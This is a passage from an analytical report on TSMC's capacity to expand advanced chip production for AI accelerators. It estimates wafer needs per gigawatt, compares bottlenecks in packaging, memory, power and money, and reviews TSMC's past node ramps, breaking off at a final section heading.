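# Can TSMC Expand Advanced Chip Production Fast Enough to Avoid an AI Chip Shortage?

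## How an AI chip is made, and what "a large multiple" would multiply

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the leading AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, and TSMC makes nearly all of them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that TSMC controls about 90 percent of the world's advanced chip fabrication.

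TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told a news conference in June 2026 that "customer demand has outstripped what we can supply" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC's two newest generations of manufacturing technology and its packaging lines were all still short of capacity. How long the shortage lasts depends largely on how far TSMC can raise its output by 2027, 2028 and 2030. "Output" can mean silicon, finished chips or computing power, which grow at quite different speeds, so this section first follows a chip through production.

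### From design to server

A chip begins as a design, which the designer hands to the foundry when it is finished. Engineers call this step the tape-out. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia tapes out six Rubin AI chips on TSMC's 3nm* lists six chips taped out for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, including processors and network chips as well as the accelerator. Testing and trial production at TSMC came next.

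TSMC mass-produces chips in factories called fabs, on silicon discs called wafers. Each wafer is 300 mm across and carries many chips. TSMC builds up the circuits layer by layer. A lithography machine projects the pattern of one layer onto the wafer, other machines etch that pattern and fill it with material, and the cycle repeats. The finest layers require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that print with it. The industry measures a fab's capacity in wafers per month. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) puts TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, which still fell short of demand.

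TSMC's customers end up with dies, the rectangles of finished silicon cut from a wafer. A lithography machine can expose only a limited area in one shot, which caps a die at roughly 800 square millimetres, and AI chip designers use all of that area. Nvidia's Rubin joins two dies of about that size, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*. Together they hold 336 billion transistors, by Nvidia's count. One defect can ruin a whole die, so larger dies have a lower yield, the share that works. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components puts the yield at 50 to 85 percent for logic dies (the ones that do the computing) at advanced nodes.

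An accelerator also needs memory right beside the logic. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make this high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory chips. Each Rubin accelerator carries up to 288 gigabytes of it, in stacks twelve chips high. Advanced packaging then joins logic and memory. TSMC's main method, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), places them side by side on an interposer, a thin wiring layer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between the two. Interposers are large by industry standards. TSMC's *CoWoS®* describes one variant that goes up to about 2,700 square millimetres and recommends two others for anything bigger. A failed package also wastes the good dies and memory inside it. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99 percent of packages survive in the mature variant, and somewhat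 fewer in the newer one that Nvidia adopted for Blackwell, the generation before Rubin.

Server makers, many of them Taiwanese, mount the packages in racks. One Rubin rack holds 72 accelerators and 36 general-purpose processors (CPUs). Nvidia counts 1,296 chips in the rack, made up of its own chips and HBM chips.

All this takes months. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 place the fabrication of the logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships, and packaging about 8 weeks before. Its newer methodology uses 10 weeks for the logic dies, but counts only from when the finished wafer leaves the fab, with one to four weeks for testing and cutting, then roughly eight for packaging, final assembly and more tests. The 16 weeks presumably include some of the wafer's time in the fab. With a 16-week lag, wafers in process at the start of October 2027 become accelerators in late January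 2028, too late to count toward 2027.

Developing the ability to make a chip takes far longer than making one. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said it takes more than five years to develop a technology and product, prepare the capacity, and ramp up production from the first wafers to full volume.

### Which chips use which node

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. TSMC's current nodes, from older to newer, are N7, N5, N3 and N2, with A14 due to enter volume production in 2028. The numbers are only names and don't correspond to any measurement on the chip. TSMC classes N7 and everything newer as "advanced", and these nodes brought in 79 percent of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%* (黃, 2026). N3 accounted for 33 percent, N5 for 28, N7 for 10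 and the new N2 for 8, up from 3 percent a quarter earlier. Because wafers on newer nodes cost more (Epoch AI's central estimates are $20,000 for N3 and $17,500 for N5), the newer nodes' share of wafers is somewhat lower than their share of revenue.

AI accelerators use a narrow part of this range. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), written for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, describes 2026 as the year when all the main accelerator families converge on N3. Until then, N3 had been used mainly for smartphones and PCs.

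| Designer | Accelerator | TSMC node |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Blackwell | N5 family (a variant sold as "4 nm") |
| Nvidia | Rubin | N3 |
| Google | TPU v7, TPU v8 | N3 |
| Amazon | Trainium2 | N5 |
| Amazon | Trainium3 | N3 |
| AMD | MI350 | N3 |
| AMD | MI400 | N2 for the compute dies, N3 for the supporting dies |

Chiam and colleagues still expected Blackwell to outsell Rubin in 2026 because Blackwell's supply chain is more mature. N5 wafers therefore remain important for AI, while N7 wafers, which TSMC also reports as advanced, add nothing to the supply of any chip in the table. N3 wafers have to supply the CPUs in a Rubin rack and the switches that connect its accelerators, as well as the accelerators themselves.

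### Four factors

The amount of AI computing that TSMC's factories add in a year is a product of four numbers:

**AI computing capacity produced per year = wafers made × AI share × working chips per wafer × computing performance per chip**

The first factor is the simplest to define, as long as one specifies which nodes it covers. For example, TSMC is converting some of its N5 machines to N3, which increases the number of N3 wafers but not the total number of advanced wafers.

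AI share is the fraction of those wafers that goes to accelerators and to the CPUs and network chips that serve them. Published figures vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI estimates that the four big designers took about 10 to 12 percent of advanced logic in 2025, counting N3 and N5 together and excluding CPUs and network chips. Chiam and colleagues put AI at just under 60 percent of N3 output in 2026, including those chips. AI's demand for wafers did grow between the two years, but these figures don't show a fivefold increase.

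Working chips per wafer depends on die size and yield. Epoch AI calculates in the opposite direction, from chips back to wafers:

wafers = accelerators ÷ (accelerators' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Suppose, as an idealized case, that a wafer has room for 60 large dies and each accelerator uses two. At a die yield of 70 percent, 42 dies work, enough for 21 accelerators, and a packaging yield of 95 percent leaves 20. Chiam and colleagues calculate that about 109,000 extra N3 wafers would allow about 0.7 million more Rubin accelerators, or only six or seven per wafer. They don't say why, but the CPUs and network chips that accompany each Rubin probably explain much of the difference. Since the AI share includes the wafers for those chips, the third factor has to be the average number of accelerators across all the AI wafers.

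Performance per chip is the easiest factor to exaggerate. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) reported that Rubin reaches 50 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion operations per second), against 10 for Blackwell, the previous generation. That fivefold gain is for arithmetic on very short, 4-bit numbers, and Nvidia's specifications mark the 50 as "sparse", meaning it relies on skipping some of the operations. Nvidia lists 35 petaflops for 4-bit training without that shortcut, which would make the gain 3.5-fold. With 16-bit numbers, Rubin reaches 4 petaflops. Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, multiples of the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 (an accelerator two generations older than Rubin), and the result depends on which kind of arithmetic they choose.

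Now let the factors move together. The numbers below are invented and deliberately round.

| | First year | Later year | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| All advanced wafers | 100 | 150 | 1.5 |
| AI share | 30% | 50% | 1.67 |
| Wafers for AI | 30 | 75 | 2.5 |
| Accelerators per AI wafer | 10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Accelerators | 300 | 600 | 2 |
| Performance per accelerator | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Computing capacity | 300 | 1,500 | 5 |

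TSMC makes 50% more wafers, and the world gets five times as much new computing capacity, even though the newer accelerator uses more silicon and each wafer therefore yields fewer of them.

"Can TSMC expand by a large multiple?" can therefore mean four things, each with a different answer in this example. Total advanced wafer production grew by a factor of 1.5, which matters most for building fabs and ordering machines. Wafers for AI grew by a factor of 2.5, because AI took 45 of the 50 added wafers and left 5 for phones, PCs and everything else. The number of accelerators doubled, which matters to data-center operators because they have to find room and power for each one. Computing capacity, which AI developers care about most, grew fivefold. People who cite different multiples to argue for pessimism or optimism may therefore agree on the underlying facts.

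In a 2024 study of how far AI training could scale by 2030, Epoch AI expected leading-edge wafer output to grow by 5 to 20 percent a year and AI die production by 30 to 100 percent. Die production could grow faster than wafer output because AI chips used only a small share of the wafers. Epoch estimated that the 2 million H100s projected for 2024 needed only about 5 percent of N5 capacity.

The factors also differ in how long they can keep growing. AI's share of wafers can't pass 100 percent. AI already takes nearly 60 percent of N3 wafers, so moving the rest to AI would give a one-time increase in its supply of about 1.7 times. After that, growth has to come from more wafers or more computing per wafer.

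### What counts as a bottleneck

The identity assumes that there is enough packaging capacity and HBM for every good die. Dies that lack either are held until both are available. The number of finished accelerators is therefore the smallest of the numbers that the supplies of logic dies, packaging capacity, and HBM could each support. A bottleneck is the input that sets this minimum while there is more than enough of the others.

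If there are enough logic chips for 1,200 accelerators, enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for 1,100 and enough packaging capacity for 1,000, output is 1,000 accelerators, and more wafers would not increase it. Expanding packaging capacity by 20 percent would raise output by only 10 percent, because there is only enough HBM for 1,100.

The bottleneck has moved this way in practice. Epoch AI finds that the four big designers used 98 to 99 percent of CoWoS capacity around the turn of 2025. TSMC then expanded packaging, and their share of it fell to about 85 percent. HBM supply tightened, and by the end of that year they were taking 97 percent of it. Logic was less of a constraint throughout because AI companies could outbid phone makers for existing wafers. By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues considered wafers the main constraint, with packaging easing.

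Chen's September report that N3, N2 and CoWoS were all short at once fits the definition less neatly. The way TSMC plans capacity may explain this. Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC has no reason to build packaging lines for dies it can't make, so it matches packaging capacity to die production. Inputs matched this way tend to run out at about the same time, and expanding only one of them then adds little output.

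### By when, and compared with what

Predicting whether a shortage will continue requires a date and an assumption about demand as well as a production multiple. The date determines which factors TSMC can change. Within a year, it can reassign wafers, convert machines and improve yields, but a fab it has not begun building could only add output later.

Whether a given multiple is large depends on demand. If the computing capacity that customers want to buy each year doubled annually from 2026, it would be four times the 2026 level in 2028 and sixteen times in 2030. A fivefold increase in annual production would more than meet demand if it arrived by 2028, but would meet less than a third of it if it took until 2030.

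## How many wafers the planned AI build-out would need

AI companies state their plans in gigawatts of data center power, while TSMC plans in wafers. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, estimated in March 2026 in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 N5 wafers and 170,000 memory wafers. He puts the cost of the whole gigawatt at roughly $50 billion. At Epoch AI's central wafer prices, the N3 and N5 wafers account for only about $1.2 billion of that.

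### Checking the 55,000

A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, equal to 88 dies of 800 square millimetres, but only 60 to 65 fit because the dies are rectangular and the wafer is round. The earlier example assumed 60 dies and came to 20 accelerators per wafer. At that rate, 55,000 wafers would make 1.1 million Rubins. A gigawatt spread over 1.1 million accelerators is about 900 watts each, which also has to cover cooling, CPUs and networking. That is far too little, since an H100, built around a single large die, can draw 700 watts by itself.

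So most of the 55,000 wafers must go to something other than Rubin's two main dies. Chiam and colleagues' estimate of six or seven additional Rubins per additional N3 wafer fits the 55,000 figure much better. At that rate, a gigawatt would power about 350,000 accelerators, at 2.8 kilowatts for each one and the equipment around it. But Chiam and colleagues also wrote for SemiAnalysis, so the agreement shows only that the firm's numbers are consistent.

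The dies for 350,000 accelerators need about 18,000 wafers, or 25,000 if half the dies fail. That leaves at least 30,000 of SemiAnalysis's estimated 55,000 wafers for CPUs, switches and network chips, which seems like a lot given that a Rubin rack has only one CPU for every two accelerators. SemiAnalysis may have allowed for poor early yields, in which case the requirement will fall as production matures. The estimate is usable, but it is more likely to be too high than too low.

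### From gigawatts to wafers

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wants to add a gigawatt of computing capacity every week by 2030, or 52 gigawatts a year. In the same interview, Patel mentioned that Elon Musk has talked about adding 100 gigawatts a year in space.

| AI capacity added per year | N3 wafers per year | N3 wafers per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 55,000 | 4,600 |
| 20 GW (Patel's estimate for the US in 2026) | 1.1 million | 92,000 |
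| 52 GW (Altman's goal) | 2.9 million | 238,000 |
| 100 GW | 5.5 million | 458,000 |

Altman's goal, which is for one company, would take about 1.4 times TSMC's entire N3 capacity in the second quarter of 2026. By 2030, many of these wafers will be N2 or A14 instead of N3. The number of wafers needed per gigawatt will also change as the chips change, because chips that use more power per unit area of silicon need fewer wafers per gigawatt.

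AI's share of N3 is just under 60 percent, or about 100,000 wafers a month, which is enough for about 22 gigawatts of Rubin a year. That is close to Patel's 20 gigawatts, but his figure covers only the United States, and much of the capacity installed in 2026 uses Blackwell chips made on N5. Worldwide additions are therefore probably well above 20 gigawatts.

Patel considers Altman's goal feasible. He calculates that the lithography machines in use by 2030 could support about 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they were used for nothing else. Altman's 52 gigawatts would be about a quarter of that. Patel expected OpenAI to have access to a similar share of the Blackwell chips deployed in 2026.

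### Contracts and ambitions

Some of the demand is already under contract. Patel says that OpenAI has five-year contracts for most of its computing capacity, and that CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, has more than 98 percent of its capacity on contracts averaging over three years. Further up the supply chain, he puts Nvidia's long-term contracts at $90 billion. Nvidia secured most of the N3 wafer supply by committing earlier than Google or Amazon did. When Google asked for more, Patel says, TSMC had sold out and could offer perhaps 5 to 10 percent extra for 2026.

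Other demand is less certain but is backed by planned spending. When Patel spoke, Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft were forecasting about $600 billion in combined capital spending for 2026. Some of that is for later years, including Google's deposits on power turbines for 2028 and 2029. Patel expects OpenAI to grow from 2 gigawatts to more than 6 during 2026, then to 12 in 2027.

OpenAI's gigawatt a week is an ambition, and the company would have to double its annual additions three years in a row to go from 6 gigawatts in 2027 to 52 in 2030. Musk's 100 gigawatts is even more speculative, and so is Google's statement, as Patel remembers it, that it has to double its computing capacity every six months.

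Revenue offers a way to estimate demand without relying on announcements. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was adding about $6 billion of revenue a month in early 2026. Patel assumed that this pace would continue for ten months, adding $60 billion, and estimated that serving those customers would take $40 billion of computing. Computing capacity rents for about $10 billion a year per gigawatt, so Anthropic would need 4 more gigawatts, not counting any increase for research and training. That would require 220,000 N3 wafers, more than a month of TSMC's total N3 output. The weak point is the assumption that revenue keeps growing by the same amount each month, though Patel notes that some people would consider it too pessimistic.

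### How large the shortage is

The most quoted measure comes from C.C. Wei, who said in a speech at an industry award ceremony in November 2025 that TSMC's advanced capacity was about three times short of what its major customers planned to use (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC says advanced‑node capacity falls ‘about three times short’ of AI demand*, 2025). He didn't say which nodes or which year he meant. If he meant 2026, demand would be around 60 gigawatts in the US alone, at a cost of $3 trillion. Patel estimates that the whole supply chain is spending about $1 trillion in 2026. Customers may well have planned to use three times as many wafers, but they can't have had the money to use them all that year.

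In July 2026, Deutsche Bank analyst Robert Sanders gave a lower estimate, telling Wei that he and his colleagues assumed demand for N3 and newer nodes was 30 to 50 percent above supply. He asked whether the real number was much larger. Wei declined to give a number but called it "a very big gap", according to TSMC's transcript. In October, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reported that Wei said customers were still raising their requests while TSMC expanded, and that he couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow.

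All this evidence comes from the seller, and Wei doesn't believe the sum of his customers' forecasts. Rental prices are better evidence because they show what buyers pay. Patel estimates that an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to deploy, spread over five years. If the supply of the newest chips were unlimited, he would expect the H100's rent to fall to about $1 an hour in 2026. But he has seen AI developers sign two- to three-year contracts at up to $2.40 an hour. Developers who pay that much for a chip two generations old presumably can't get enough new ones.

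TSMC has chosen not to raise prices enough to bring demand down to supply. According to the headline of *It will be a long time before we can meet customer demand* (Morales, 2026), Wei promised shareholders that he would keep prices stable. Demand exceeds supply at those prices, and some buyers would drop out if TSMC charged more.

### What TSMC's growth forecasts imply

TSMC's forecast of its revenue from AI accelerators has risen over the past year:

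- In October 2025 the standing forecast was growth in the mid-40s percent a year. Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* has Wei describing the outlook as "a little bit better than that".
- In January 2026 the company raised it to the mid-to-high 50s for 2024 to 2029, in TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).
- In July Wei would say only that growth was "stronger and stronger and stronger" and gave no number.
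- In October the January range was back, with the comment that growth was likely to be higher, according to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*.

The change in the growth rate compounds over time. Revenue grows 6.4-fold in five years at 45 percent a year, and 9.5-fold at 57 percent. At 57 percent, revenue would be 1.6 times its 2026 level in 2027 and 2.5 times in 2028. If that rate continued for one year beyond the forecast, revenue would reach about 6 times its 2026 level in 2030.

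These multiples are for revenue, and the number of wafers grows more slowly than revenue if the price per wafer rises. Brett Simpson, an analyst at Arete Research, estimated on the January call that TSMC's average wafer price had risen about 20 percent for the second year in a row, partly because customers were moving to newer nodes. If AI wafer prices rose as fast, revenue growth of 57 percent would mean only 31 percent more wafers each year, and the multiple for 2030 would be about 3 instead of 6. That is probably too low, because AI chips were already on fairly new nodes and Epoch AI's central price for an N3 wafer is only 14 percent above its price for N5.

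The forecast also doesn't measure demand, since TSMC can't count revenue from wafers it has no capacity to make. On the January call, a Goldman Sachs analyst asked how many gigawatts the forecast would support. Wei gave no figure, but said that TSMC's wafers were "still not enough".

### Could power or money run out first?

If customers can't power, house or pay for the chips, the wafer counts above overstate what TSMC needs to make. Chen (2026) reported in June, in *TSMC says AI demand is straining the entire supply chain*, that Wei listed power among the bottlenecks, along with chip capacity, equipment and upstream suppliers. Patel counts power and data centers among the bottlenecks of earlier years, and says data-center delays have kept several cloud companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, from delivering all the capacity they promised.

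For the next year or two, though, most of the evidence points to chips as the bottleneck. When Wei asked the cloud companies about electricity, they said they had started working on it five or six years earlier and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". In January he told the Goldman Sachs analyst that the bottleneck was still TSMC's wafer supply and not power, adding, "Not yet." *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) quotes Wei as saying in October that TSMC had sent its own teams to check construction and power supply at US data centers, and that the feedback so far was good. TSMC has an interest in a positive answer, but it also has a strong reason to find out the truth, because its fabs would sit idle if customers had to store chips they couldn't power.

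Patel says Google has to fill data centers with Nvidia's GPUs because it can't get enough of its own TPUs made, even though TPUs would serve it better. This supports the same conclusion, since Google, at least, had buildings and power ready before it had enough TPUs.

Construction times are another reason to expect chips to remain the limit. A data center takes less than a year to build (Amazon has finished some in eight months), while a fab takes two to three years. A shortage of data centers can still delay the deployment of chips for a few quarters, but builders can respond to it sooner than chipmakers can respond to a shortage of fabs. This argument is weaker for electricity, since the turbines Google is reserving won't arrive until 2028 and 2029.

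Money is the more serious constraint later in the decade. Asian chip stocks fell sharply on the day of TSMC's October results. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다*, attributes the fall to higher interest rates, doubts about whether AI companies could fund their plans, and calls to slow AI development. TSMC replied that demand exceeded supply even after accounting for its customers' finances and access to power, and that it expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026.

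That may be right for 2027 but wrong by 2030. At $50 billion per gigawatt, 52 gigawatts a year would cost $2.6 trillion a year, and 100 gigawatts would cost $5 trillion, about five times what Patel says the whole supply chain is spending in 2026. AI developers can spread the cost by renting, at $10 to $13 billion a year per gigawatt. But after adding 52 gigawatts, OpenAI would owe at least $520 billion more in rent every year, and the companies it rents from would still have to raise the $2.6 trillion up front. Chips are the likelier limit through 2027, and probably 2028. A high forecast of wafer demand for 2030 depends mostly on AI revenue continuing to grow very fast, because customers couldn't find the money otherwise.

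### Required multiples

The table below combines the current shortage with three levels of demand in 2030. The low case assumes the whole industry adds only the 52 gigawatts a year that Altman wants for OpenAI. In the middle case the industry adds 100 gigawatts a year. In the high case OpenAI reaches its goal and keeps its current share of about a quarter, so the industry adds 208. For 2026, the low and middle cases use the analysts' range, with demand at 1.3 and 1.5 times supply. The high case uses 2, a guess between that range and Wei's figure of 3. Demand then grows at a steady rate to its 2030 level.

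Each multiple is the output needed in that year divided by 2026 output, taken as 20 gigawatts. The last two rows show TSMC's forecast for comparison.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 | Wafers per month in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 238,000 |
| Middle demand | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 458,000 |
| High demand | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 10.4 | 953,000 |
| TSMC's forecast, as revenue | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 6.1 | |
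| The same, if wafer prices rise 20% a year | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.9 | |

An error in the 55,000 figure would change the wafer counts but not the multiples. An error in the 20-gigawatt figure would matter more: if the world is really adding 30 gigawatts in 2026, the multiples for 2030 fall by a third, and the middle case needs 3.3 times today's output instead of 5. In the table, TSMC's forecast roughly keeps up with low demand and falls short of middle demand in both 2027 and 2028. Whether TSMC catches up by 2030 depends on how much of the forecast revenue comes from more wafers and how much from higher prices per wafer.

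## How fast TSMC's output has grown in past ramps

From 2022 to 2025, TSMC's revenue growth came entirely from earning more per wafer. TSMC's *Letter to Shareholders* for 2022 reports revenue of $75.9 billion on shipments of 15.3 million wafers. For 2025, TSMC reported 61 percent more revenue, $122.4 billion, on slightly fewer wafers, 15.0 million. Revenue per wafer rose from about $5,000 to about $8,200.

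Those shipments cover every node, including old processes for sensors and power chips. Much of the rise in revenue per wafer came from a shift to newer nodes, whose wafers cost several times as much. So TSMC made far more wafers on advanced nodes in 2025 than in 2022, even though its total didn't grow. TSMC doesn't publish wafer counts by node, so outsiders have to estimate them from revenue.

### From revenue to wafers

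Epoch AI estimates how many wafers TSMC makes by dividing TSMC's revenue from a node by the price of a wafer. In the third quarter of 2025, TSMC (2025) reported revenue of $33.1 billion, with N3 at 23 percent of wafer revenue and N5 at 37 percent. These percentages don't apply to the full $33.1 billion, which also includes revenue from packaging, testing and making masks (the patterned plates used in lithography).

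Epoch AI's own result suggests how much to deduct. Epoch AI estimates that the world's foundries made 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers at 3 to 5 nm from about September 2024 to August 2025, the period when they made the dies for 2025's accelerators. TSMC's full revenue, divided by Epoch AI's central wafer prices and scaled up for the 10 percent of production that TSMC doesn't control, would give 3.9 million. Deducting 14 percent brings that to the middle of Epoch AI's range. For the third quarter of 2025, the calculation is then:

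- Wafer revenue: $33.1 billion × 0.86 = $28.5 billion
- N3: $28.5 billion × 23% ÷ $20,000 = about 330,000 wafers, or 110,000 a month
- N5: $28.5 billion × 37% ÷ $17,500 = about 600,000 wafers, or 200,000 a month

The prices are the weakest input. If N3 wafers cost 10 percent more than assumed, TSMC made 9 percent fewer of them than estimated. Still, TSMC's fourth-quarter results imply about 135,000 N3 wafers a month, which is plausible given that TechNode reported 160,000 to 175,000 a month for the second quarter of 2026.

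The same method gives annual figures. The revenue shares come from TSMC for 2019, TSMC (2024) for 2023, Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2024 Q4 法說會逐字稿* for 2024 and MarketBeat (2026) for 2025. The assumed price of an N7 wafer is $10,000.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 share of wafer revenue | 27% | 27% | 19% | 17% | 14% |
| N5 share | – | 26% | 33% | 34% | 36% |
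| N3 share | – | – | 6% | 18% | 24% |
| N7 wafers, millions (estimate) | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| N5 wafers, millions (estimate) | – | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| N3 wafers, millions (estimate) | – | – | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| N7 and newer, millions (estimate) | 0.8 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| N5 and newer, millions (estimate) | – | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| All wafers shipped, millions | 10.1 | 15.3 | 12.0 | 12.9 | 15.0 |

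By this estimate, advanced nodes made up a third of the wafers TSMC shipped in 2025 but brought in three-quarters of its wafer revenue.

### The first three years of a node

TSMC began volume production of N7 in 2018, N5 in the first half of 2020, N3 in the fourth quarter of 2022 and N2 in the fourth quarter of 2025. The monthly figures below are estimated shipments, used as a proxy for capacity.

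| Node | About one year after the start | About two years | About three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | 65,000 | 105,000 | 120,000 |
| N5 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 95,000 |
| N3 | 40,000 | 100,000 | 135,000 |

N7 output rose fastest at first, then levelled off. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Q4* reports that N7 brought in 35 percent of wafer revenue by the end of 2019, which implies that it had already passed 100,000 wafers a month. Two years later, N7's share was 27 percent and N5's was 23 percent, according to TSMC (2022).

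The first N5 figure comes from reported shipments, so it doesn't depend on wafer prices. *TSMC Manufacturing Update* (Frumusanu, 2021) reported that TSMC had shipped 500,000 N5 wafers by June 2021, or roughly 40,000 a month since shipments began. The third N5 figure is for 2023, when demand for chips slumped, so N5 capacity was probably higher than that figure. TSMC had planned to double its 2020 capacity in 2021 and add another 75 percent in 2022, which would bring it to 3.5 times the 2020 level. In August 2022, it told a symposium that N5 capacity that year would be more than four times the 2020 level (Taipei Times, 2022). If shipments at the end of 2021 reflect the doubling, N5 capacity was about 120,000 wafers a month by the end of 2022.

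N3 had the slowest first year. Chiam and colleagues write that its first variant, N3B, had yield problems and cost too much for the extra density it offered. Its successor, N3E, which TSMC began making in volume in 2023, is cheaper because it needs far fewer EUV layers. N3 made up only 6 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in 2023, but 15 percent in the fourth quarter (TSMC, 2024). About 70 percent of N3's 2023 revenue therefore came in the last three months, a full year after volume production of N3 began.

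After that, N3 grew quickly. A TSMC fab director said in May 2024 that N3 capacity would more than triple that year and still fall short of demand, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Says Tripling 3nm Capacity This Year Still Not Enough* (2024). By the fourth quarter, N3 made up 26 percent of wafer revenue (TrendForce, 2025).

N2 has only a short record. In the fourth quarter of 2025, N3, N5 and N7 accounted for all of the 77 percent that TSMC reported for advanced nodes, so N2's share was too small to show. TSMC executive Cliff Hou expects N2's first-year output to be 45 percent higher than N3's was, according to Taipei Times (2026). This target is modest. N3's first-year output was about 180,000 wafers, so N2 would reach about 260,000, or 22,000 a month.

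### Why yield matters more for AI chips

A new node produces more defects than a mature one, and engineers reduce them by running wafers, finding what went wrong and adjusting the process. A common approximation is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Suppose a new node has 0.2 defects per square centimetre and gets down to 0.05 as it matures. The yield of a phone chip with an area of 1 square centimetre rises from 82 to 95 percent. For an AI die of 8 square centimetres, it rises from 20 to 67 percent. The same wafers now hold more than three times as many working AI dies, but only 16 percent more phone chips.

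This is one reason phone makers usually adopt a node first. Their small dies are profitable while the defect rate is still high, and their orders give TSMC the volume it needs to lower that rate. As the rate falls, the supply of AI chips from a new node can grow much faster than the number of wafers produced.

Some nodes start with better yields than others. Frumusanu reported that N5's yields were already better than N7's had ever been. TSMC attributed this to N5's greater use of EUV, which simplified manufacturing because one EUV exposure can replace several with the older kind of light. But EUV exposures are expensive, and N3B needed so many that TSMC reduced the number in N3E.

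### One node or all of them

A single node can grow very quickly by taking over machines and customers from an older one. N6, an improved version of N7, is an example. Frumusanu reported that N6 made up 15 percent of the N7 family's capacity at the end of 2020, and that TSMC expected its share to reach about half by the end of 2021. TSMC planned to expand the whole family's capacity by only 14 percent in 2021, so N6 capacity would grow about 3.7-fold that year, with at least two-thirds of the increase coming from existing N7 lines.

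Growth in total advanced output is slower, and the rate depends heavily on what counts as advanced. TSMC counted 16 nm as advanced in its 2019 annual report but later drew the line at 7 nm. Wccftech's *TSMC Shares Major EUV Chipmaking Lead and Plans For 2nm Production Plant* reports growth of 30 percent a year under the broader definition. At its 2022 symposium, TSMC said advanced capacity was growing 70 percent a year from 2018 to 2022, but did not define "advanced". That would be an eightfold increase in four years, which is plausible only if the count started with N7 in its first year.

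| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wafers shipped | 2018–2025 | 5% | 15 years |
| Advanced capacity (company figure) | 2018–2022 | 70% | 1.3 years |
| Advanced capacity (company figure) | 2020–2024 | over 25% | about 3 years |
| N7 and newer wafers (estimate) | 2019–2022 | 50% | 1.7 years |
| N7 and newer wafers (estimate) | 2022–2025 | 22% | 3.5 years |
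| N5 and newer wafers (estimate) | 2022–2025 | 52% | 1.6 years |
| N5 capacity (company figure) | 2020–2022 | over 100% | under 1 year |
| N3 wafers (estimate) | late 2023–late 2025 | 79% | 1.2 years |

The first row starts from the 10.8 million wafers TSMC shipped in 2018. At the growth rate in that row, total shipments wouldn't double until the 2030s. TSMC's total capacity grew about as slowly, from 12–13 million wafers a year in 2018 to 17–18 million in 2025.

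The "over 25 percent" figure comes from the May 2024 forum. TrendForce describes it as covering processes "below 7nm", but it must include 7 nm, because N5 alone more than quadrupled in the first two of those four years. More recently, Taipei Times reported that Hou put N3 capacity growth at about 25 percent a year from 2022 to 2027. That would triple capacity over five years, but TSMC had already announced a tripling in 2024 alone, so Hou may have been describing a broader group of nodes.

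### Has TSMC ever tripled its advanced output in three years?

TSMC's output of wafers on N7 and newer nodes grew an estimated 3.4-fold from 2019 to 2022, starting from a small base of about 0.8 million wafers in 2019, N7's first full year. From 2022 to 2025, it grew only an estimated 1.8-fold.

N5 and newer nodes are more relevant to AI, because the accelerators now in production use them. Their output grew about 3.5-fold from 2022 to 2025. This estimate is probably a little high, because it assumes wafer prices stayed constant. If TSMC charged 15 percent less for N5 in 2022, output grew only threefold. TSMC's factories were nearly full in 2022, so recovery from the slump doesn't explain the growth.

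TSMC's annual output on N5 and newer nodes grew by about 1.2 million wafers from 2024 to 2025. At roughly 60,000 wafers per gigawatt, that would be enough for 20 gigawatts of AI chips if AI companies got all the added wafers.

### How well the record predicts the next ramp

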